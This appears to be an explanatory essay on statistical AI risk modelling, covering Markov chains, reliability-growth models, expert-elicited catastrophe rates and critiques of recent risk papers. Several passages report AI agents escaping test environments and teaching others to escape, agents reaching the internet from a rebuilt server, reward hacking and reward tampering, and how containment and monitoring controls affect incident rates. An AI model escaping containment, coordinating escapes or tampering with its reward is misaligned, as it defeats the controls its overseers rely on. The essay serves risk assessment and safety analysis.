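A successful alarm can make the danger it detects look small. Suppose that events in U cause harm at a rate of 0.1 per hour and that staff contain them at 0.4 per hour, so 20% end in harm. If a new alarm raises the containment rate to 1.9 per hour, the share falls to 5%. An analyst who looked only at the new records might conclude that these events were fairly harmless and recommend removing the alarm, which would raise the share to 20% again.

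Recording the hours avoids this mistake. With the alarm, 100 events would spend about 50 hours in U and cause harm five times. Dividing five by 50 gives the original harm rate of 0.1 per hour, because faster containment reduced both the harm and the time in which it could occur. As with censored records, this works only if staff do not respond fastest to the most dangerous events.

If a developer withholds the models with the worst pre-release safety forecasts, nobody finds out whether those forecasts were right. The published record of accuracy then covers only models that looked safe enough to release.

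Pauses reduce the number of events by reducing operating time. If critical events begin at a rate of five per year of operation and the developer pauses for a month after each one, the average cycle of operation and pause lasts 0.2 + 0.083 years. This gives about 3.5 events per calendar year, and the long-run annual risk falls from 9.5% to about 7%, although the system is just as dangerous while it runs. An analyst should therefore make "paused" a separate state and count only operating time as exposure. Otherwise, the estimated rate will be too low if the developer later shortens the pauses.

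A pause lowers the rate itself only if the developer uses it to fix the cause. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July with a rebuilt server, agents reached the internet again within about a day.

### Faults that developers find and fix

Software engineers use *reliability-growth models* to describe programs that fail less often as developers remove faults. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, a program starts with K faults, and each causes failures at a rate λ until developers fix it. After i − 1 fixes, the failure rate is [K − (i − 1)]λ. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain with constant rates, whose state is the number of remaining faults. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (2025) lists the model's assumptions, including independent failures, testing that resembles real use, and immediate repairs that introduce no new faults.

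A variant by Goel and Okumoto allows for unsuccessful repairs by setting the failure rate to [K − p(i − 1)]λ. The 2025 paper calls p the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula makes sense only if p is the probability that a repair works, because the failure rate never falls when p = 0.

The better-known Goel–Okumoto model is a Poisson process whose rate changes over time. If a program has an average of *a* faults and each comes to light at a rate b, the expected number of failures by time t is:

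m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The failure rate is abe^(−bt), the derivative of the expected cumulative number of failures, and it falls toward zero. If a system has ten faults and half are found in the first year, b is ln 2, or 0.69 per year. The developer would expect 5 critical events in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third. If each event has a 2% chance of escalating, the annual risk of at least one serious incident would fall from 9.5% to 4.9% and then 2.5%.

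Pan and colleagues suggest treating retraining, revised policies and stricter permission checks as the repairs, but a new version can also introduce faults. If new versions add five faults a year, the number of critical events settles at five a year, no matter how quickly staff find them. Faster detection only reduces the number of faults present at any one time. The rises and falls in hateful content between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 also fit poorly with a model in which failures can only become rarer.

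*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports that its Markov chain for agents takes the Goel–Okumoto form when failures are rare. The chain's probabilities are constant, so the similar curve is not evidence that developers are fixing faults.

### Agents that share what they find

Many reliability calculations treat separate runs as independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several models from software testing that relax this assumption, including a two-state Markov chain in which the result of one test affects the next. Such dependence can make estimates of the failure rate much less precise. If successive results in this chain have a correlation of 0.5, 300 tests estimate the rate about as precisely as 100 independent ones.

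Agents that run on the same model are also prone to common-cause failure, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents often failed together. Agents that share findings are dependent in another way, because one agent's success changes what the others can do.

Suppose that 100 agents each have a 0.001 chance per hour of escaping a test environment. In one version, they work alone. In the other, the first agent to escape tells the rest how, and their escape rate rises to 0.5 per hour. The table shows the results after ten hours.

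| | Working alone | Sharing findings |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent gets out | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Average number that get out | 1 | 54 |
| At least ten get out | under 1 in 10 million | 62.5% |

Sharing doesn't affect the chance of a first escape, but it makes a mass escape almost certain to follow, given enough time. If serious harm requires many agents, the calculation for independent runs would leave out nearly all of the risk. Tests with a single agent could measure the rate of 0.001 but not the rate of 0.5. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion recruited one another in a similar way.

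A Markov chain can still describe this situation if its state is the number of agents that have escaped. For 100 identical agents, the chain needs 101 states, with constant rates between them. A chain for one agent would show a rate that suddenly jumps, and an analyst might wrongly attribute the jump to the date.

### What past records leave open

Suppose the developer whose critical events double every four months reaches the end of the first year with 17 events. More than half would typically fall in the last four months, so an analyst could probably tell that the rate had risen. This would have been difficult earlier in the year. A typical count after four months is two, and a constant rate of five a year would produce at least two about half the time. A typical count after eight months is seven, and the same constant rate would produce at least that many in about 5% of cases.

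Even a perfect estimate of the past rate does not determine the next year's. If events occurred at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and the record ends at time T, its likelihood under a changing rate λ(t) is:

λ(t₁) × λ(t₂) × ⋯ × λ(tₙ) × exp(−∫ λ(t) dt), where the integral runs from 0 to T

This formula contains no rates after T, so two models that agree until T fit the record equally well, even if they differ greatly afterwards and the record contains many events. The table gives three assumptions about the second year, all with the same first year and a 2% escalation probability.

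| Assumption about the second year | Expected critical events | Risk of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| A repair restores the original rate of five a year | 5 | 9.5% |
| The rate stays at its year-end level of 40 a year | 40 | 55% |
| The rate keeps doubling every four months | 135 | 93% |

The analyst needs evidence from outside the record, such as the developer's plans for new models, permissions and staffing, to choose among these assumptions. Without it, the analyst can only report the risk under each one.

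## Catastrophic outcomes and rates set by expert judgement

There are no recorded cases of the worst outcomes, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of control over AI systems. An analyst can still include such an outcome as the final state of a Markov chain, but has no observed transitions into it from which to estimate a rate. Extinction would leave nobody to record it, so the count of observed extinctions would be zero whatever the true rate. The rate of this last transition therefore has to come from expert judgement.

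### Turning an expert's probability into a rate

Experts usually give a probability over a period, such as 10% over a century. If the rate is constant, a probability P over T years corresponds to this rate:

q = −ln(1 − P)/T

An expert's estimate of 10% over a century gives a q of about 0.00105 a year. If the rate changes over time, the estimate determines only its integral over the century, −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The analyst has to decide how to spread that total over the years.

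When catastrophes are rare, years without one do little to settle disagreements between experts about the rate. Suppose one expert puts the rate at 0.1% a year and another at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the first expert is right and 90% if the second is. After ten such years, an analyst who initially trusted both equally would raise the first expert's chance of being right only from 50% to 52%.

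How an analyst combines expert estimates can affect the estimated rate of catastrophe more than a decade of observation. If two experts put the probability of a catastrophe over the same century at 0.1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 1%.

### Eleven catastrophes in one chain

*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives estimates of the probability of various existential catastrophes over the next century. Ismam, a writer with a background in insurance, turned these estimates into a continuous-time Markov chain in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The chain has one transient state, in which no catastrophe has happened, and eleven absorbing states.

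| Catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the century | Ismam's assumption about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | Doubles every 5 years |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | Constant |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3.3% | Constant |
| Other human-made risks | 2% | Constant |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | Peaks around 2050 at twice its baseline |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Doubles every 10 years |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | Constant |
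| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | Constant |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 0.01% | Constant |
| Asteroids or comets | 0.0001% | Constant |
| Stellar explosions | 0.0000001% | Constant |

The total risk over the century is 17.8%. Nuclear war and climate change each have a probability of 0.1% in isolation, but in the chain they come first in only 0.095% and 0.088% of cases, because another catastrophe may happen before them. The figure for climate change is lower because more of its risk falls late in the century. Eliminating nuclear war would reduce the total by 0.082 percentage points rather than 0.095, because some worlds spared a nuclear war would suffer another catastrophe instead. Eliminating the risk from AI would reduce the total to 8.7%.

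Of these results, only the order in which catastrophes occur requires a Markov chain. The total is 1 minus the product of the eleven probabilities of avoiding each catastrophe, and it stays at 17.8% however the rates vary within the century. Ismam notes that Ord's book contains the same calculation. The chain adds timing, but takes it entirely from the third column, which Ismam offers only as a demonstration.

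The expected time until a catastrophe is 194 years. This result also depends on assumptions about the years after the first century, for which Ismam sets the climate rate to zero and keeps the AI rate at its final level. Those later years contribute about 100 of the 194. If the AI rate also fell to zero, the expected time would be about 1,000 years.

### An error in the AI row

The post gives the yearly rate of an AI catastrophe as 7.14 × 10⁻⁶ × 2^(0.2t), with t in years, which doubles every five years. Its integral over the century is:

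7.14 × 10⁻⁶ × (2²⁰ − 1)/(0.2 ln 2) ≈ 54

A 10% risk of an AI catastrophe requires the catastrophe rate, integrated over time, to equal 0.105. If the integral were 54, a catastrophe would be practically certain within the century and have even odds of happening within 69 years.

Replacing 2^(0.2t) with 2^(0.1t), so that the rate doubles every ten years, gives an integral of 0.105. Ten-year doubling also reproduces Ismam's expected time of 194 years, while five-year doubling with a starting rate that fits the 10% would give about 148 years. The error therefore seems to be in the table, not the results.

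The choice of doubling time still matters a great deal for anyone deciding what to do now, because Ord's 10% risk for the century is consistent with very different risks in the first decade. With ten-year doubling, half of the century's AI risk falls in the last decade, and the risk in the first decade is 0.01%. The first-decade risk would be about 1% with a constant rate, and about one in three million with correctly fitted five-year doubling.

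### Memory and uncertainty about the rate

Ismam writes that every existential risk that comes to mind is memoryless. The only exception the post considers is that a long period of severe warming might raise other risks more than a short one, an effect Ismam expects to be small. One commenter replied that how earlier problems ended might affect later ones. Another suggested adding states to record some of this history, such as a state for an ongoing war between great powers.

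A third comment is more serious. Ord's estimates include his uncertainty about the rates themselves, which a chain with one fixed rate per catastrophe ignores. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a 50% risk of catastrophe per century, and an 80% chance that it poses no risk. The expert's estimate for the first century is 10%. If that century passes safely, the 50% case becomes less likely, and the estimate for the second century falls to 5.6%. Over ten centuries the total risk is 20%, while a constant 10% per century would give 65%. The estimate falls for the same reason that the hazard falls in a mixed population, except that the mixture here consists of possible rates for one world.

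This uncertainty does not change the risk for the first century, but it can greatly change the expected time. In the example, the expected time is infinite because the catastrophe has a four-in-five chance of never happening. The post suggests drawing the rates from a distribution in a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs, but its published results use single values.

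### Five multiplied probabilities

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) uses a Monte Carlo simulation to study incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. An external incident requires five events in order: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes containment, obtains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and avoids detection. The simulation multiplies the five conditional probabilities.

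Each probability p depends on the agent and on the controls around it. For escape, the formula is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × weakness of isolation

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. With the average inputs for weak controls, 0.625 and 0.714, the probability of escape is 53%. The other four probabilities are 36%, 46%, 32% and 75%, and the product of all five is 2.1%. The simulation gives a slightly higher figure, partly because greater capability raises an agent's chance of success at each of four stages.

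| Controls | Simulated incident rate |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.09% |
| All strong | 0.30% |

Ozer and colleagues chose every input and coefficient themselves and fitted none to data. They state that the absolute rates cannot be validated and recommend using only the comparison between controls. To test that comparison, they ran the model 300 times, each time multiplying every coefficient by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. In every run, strong controls at every stage had the lowest incident rate and weak controls had the highest.

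This test is less reassuring than it sounds because, in the equations, a stronger control can only reduce the probability of an incident, and a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 cannot reverse that. Apart from random noise, the combination with the strongest controls was bound to rank first. The ranking of isolation and monitoring could have changed, but the paper does not report whether it did.

Ozer and colleagues also compare their 2.5% with an experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. They consider the two figures roughly compatible, but theirs is 18 times as high, and the experiment did not involve breaking into another organisation.

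### Benchmarks, simulated experts and borrowed distributions

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) base more of their inputs on evidence. For a type of cyberattack, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these figures for attackers without AI, using historical data where possible. Experts then take a series of benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and estimate, for each task, what the figures would be if attackers had a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

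The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. This can take up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, so Murray and colleagues also ask a language model to answer in the role of five different cybersecurity experts.

In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a human reviewer, who objected to all three. In another, the language model's estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. These checks show that the estimates are fairly coherent, but people and language models can agree and still be wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers.

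*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using distributions from similar processes until data on AI exist. For instance, a model of how long a warehouse robot takes could start from the times of older machines, with a small added chance of an extreme delay. The paper applies this method to an invented delivery business in which AI takes over forecasting, picking and delivery.

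The results depend on how the stages are connected. One version links their costs with a *copula*, a formula that specifies how strongly several quantities vary together. The cost that only 5% of runs exceed then falls from 42.8 to 30.6 when every stage uses AI. A second version uses a Markov chain with states such as minor and major failure, and the same change raises that cost from 91.4 to 166.6. There is no real business to compare them with, so nobody can tell which version is more accurate.

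Borrowed distributions can also contain mistakes that are hard to notice. Perrier adds a 2% chance of an extreme error to the AI forecasts, but the distribution chosen for these errors has a mean of only 3.7. Ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so about 32% of them are larger than 10 in size, compared with about 5% of the errors meant to be extreme.

| Method | Inputs | Tests of the output |
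|---|---|---|
| Ismam | Ord's estimates and assumed timing | None |
| Ozer and colleagues | Assumed distributions and coefficients | Varied coefficients, rough comparison with one experiment |
| Murray and colleagues | Historical data, benchmarks, human and simulated experts | Checks of consistency and agreement |
| Perrier | Borrowed distributions with assumed changes for AI | None, invented example only |

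None of the four has compared its predicted risk with how often the harm actually occurred.

### When a Markov chain adds something to an event tree

The five-stage simulation is an event tree with one path to harm. Murray and colleagues use a *Bayesian network*, which also multiplies conditional probabilities but lets one cause, such as an attacker's skill, affect several steps. They considered Markov models and concluded that these need many states and "parameters that are rarely observed".

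This objection is right when only the eventual risk matters. In the four-state example, calculating the 2% escalation probability takes two probabilities with a tree and four rates with the chain. The extra numbers help only with questions about timing, such as the risk within two hours.

A chain becomes more useful when a system can recover and fail again. Suppose intruders cause serious harm in 20% of break-ins and staff evict them in the other 80%, but half of those evicted get back in. If p is the probability of eventual harm after a break-in, then:

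p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × p

Solving the chain gives 33%. An event tree gives 20% if it covers only the first break-in and 28% if it covers two, and each further round needs new branches. The chain covers any number of rounds with one extra transition. An analyst who modelled the Hugging Face case as a tree would also have to decide in advance how many times agents could escape from a rebuilt server.

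Extra states can also show when the danger is greatest, which a single average rate would hide. Ismam suggests adding "elevated" states, such as severe warming, which make some catastrophes more likely without being catastrophes themselves. Suppose great-power wars begin at a rate of 0.01 a year and end at 0.25 a year, and that the rate of engineered pandemics is ten times higher during a war. The world would be at war about 4% of the time, but about 29% of the pandemic risk would fall during wars.

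That result needs three more numbers from the experts, and Ord's estimates include none of them. If the experts have no evidence about how wars affect pandemics, the extra state only makes their guess more elaborate. A chain with a single transient state and no way back, as in Ismam's model, adds little unless the analyst has good reasons for the assumed timing.

### Missing scenarios

Analysts can assign probabilities only to outcomes that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning if analysts cannot list the possible outcomes.

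Omitting a path to harm from a model makes the total probability of harm too low. If a model contains two independent paths with probabilities of 2% and 3%, the total is 4.9%. A third independent path with a probability of 5% would raise it to 9.7%. Varying the first two probabilities would not reveal that the third path is missing.

It is especially difficult to list every way an AI system can fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI systems can fail in ways that are missing from the analyst's diagram. For example, when the agents at OpenAI turned a package server into a message board, they created a route that an analyst might well have left out.

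One way to account for paths that nobody has listed is to add a catch-all state and guess its rate. Ord's list includes "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks, which together make up more than a quarter of the total rate over the century. Nobody can check these two figures, but leaving them out would amount to guessing zero. Murray and colleagues leave out such a term for simplicity and acknowledge that they have not covered every path. In cybersecurity, their categories of attacker, target and method give 560 combinations, and they model only a small selection, biased towards attacks that have been common in the past.

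Carpenter and colleagues propose a more systematic search, in which one group would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. They take the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. The precedent is only partial, because the programme asked for the cost of the attack but not its probability. A fuller list of catastrophes would improve the states in a Markov chain, but the transition rates between them would still be unknown.

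### The case for explicit numbers and against them

Numbers make disagreements easier to locate. When two people who both put the risk from AI at 10% have to specify rates, they may discover that one expects most of it within twenty years and the other after eighty. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to refute. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage stays the same, the analyst has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could be defended after almost any result. Numbers also allow regulators to set limits. American aviation rules, for example, require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours.

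Many decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. Ismam reports the total risk as 0.1784552, although it depends mostly on Ord's round estimate of 10% for AI. The total would be 11% if that estimate were 3%, and 36% if it were 30%. Errors also compound when an analyst multiplies estimates. If each of five probabilities is 50% too high, their product is 7.6 times the correct value. Even in the nuclear precursor program, which had detailed records of each event, two teams' estimates for the same event differed by a factor of about 700.

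*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that more detailed models would help with so little data. More detail can create a "false sense of accuracy" because the results may depend on assumptions with little evidence behind them. The number of possible correlations between parameters also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Most current models assume that parameters are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too.

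Analysts also cannot check these models against past catastrophes, the way they can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, for example by running an experiment to measure how much an AI system helps inexperienced hackers. They warn that language models used as experts may share the blind spots of the systems they assess.

They conclude that many current models may only give lower bounds on the risk, because so many scenarios are missing. Such a model can still be useful when it puts the risk above an acceptable limit, because adding the missing scenarios would only raise the estimate. But a result below the limit does not show that the system is safe. This reasoning also assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, which is uncertain when they come from experts.

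Because data are lacking, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. A band of 1–10% for the final step of an escalation would reflect the assessors' uncertainty better than an estimate of 3.7%, but a developer might not be able to tell from it whether a new safeguard had halved the risk.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of a risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them, which may be enough to make a decision. Such a shared result is informative only if the models could have produced different ones. The 300 variations by Ozer and colleagues could hardly have changed which option came first, whereas AI raised the 5% cost threshold in one version of Perrier's delivery business and lowered it in the other.
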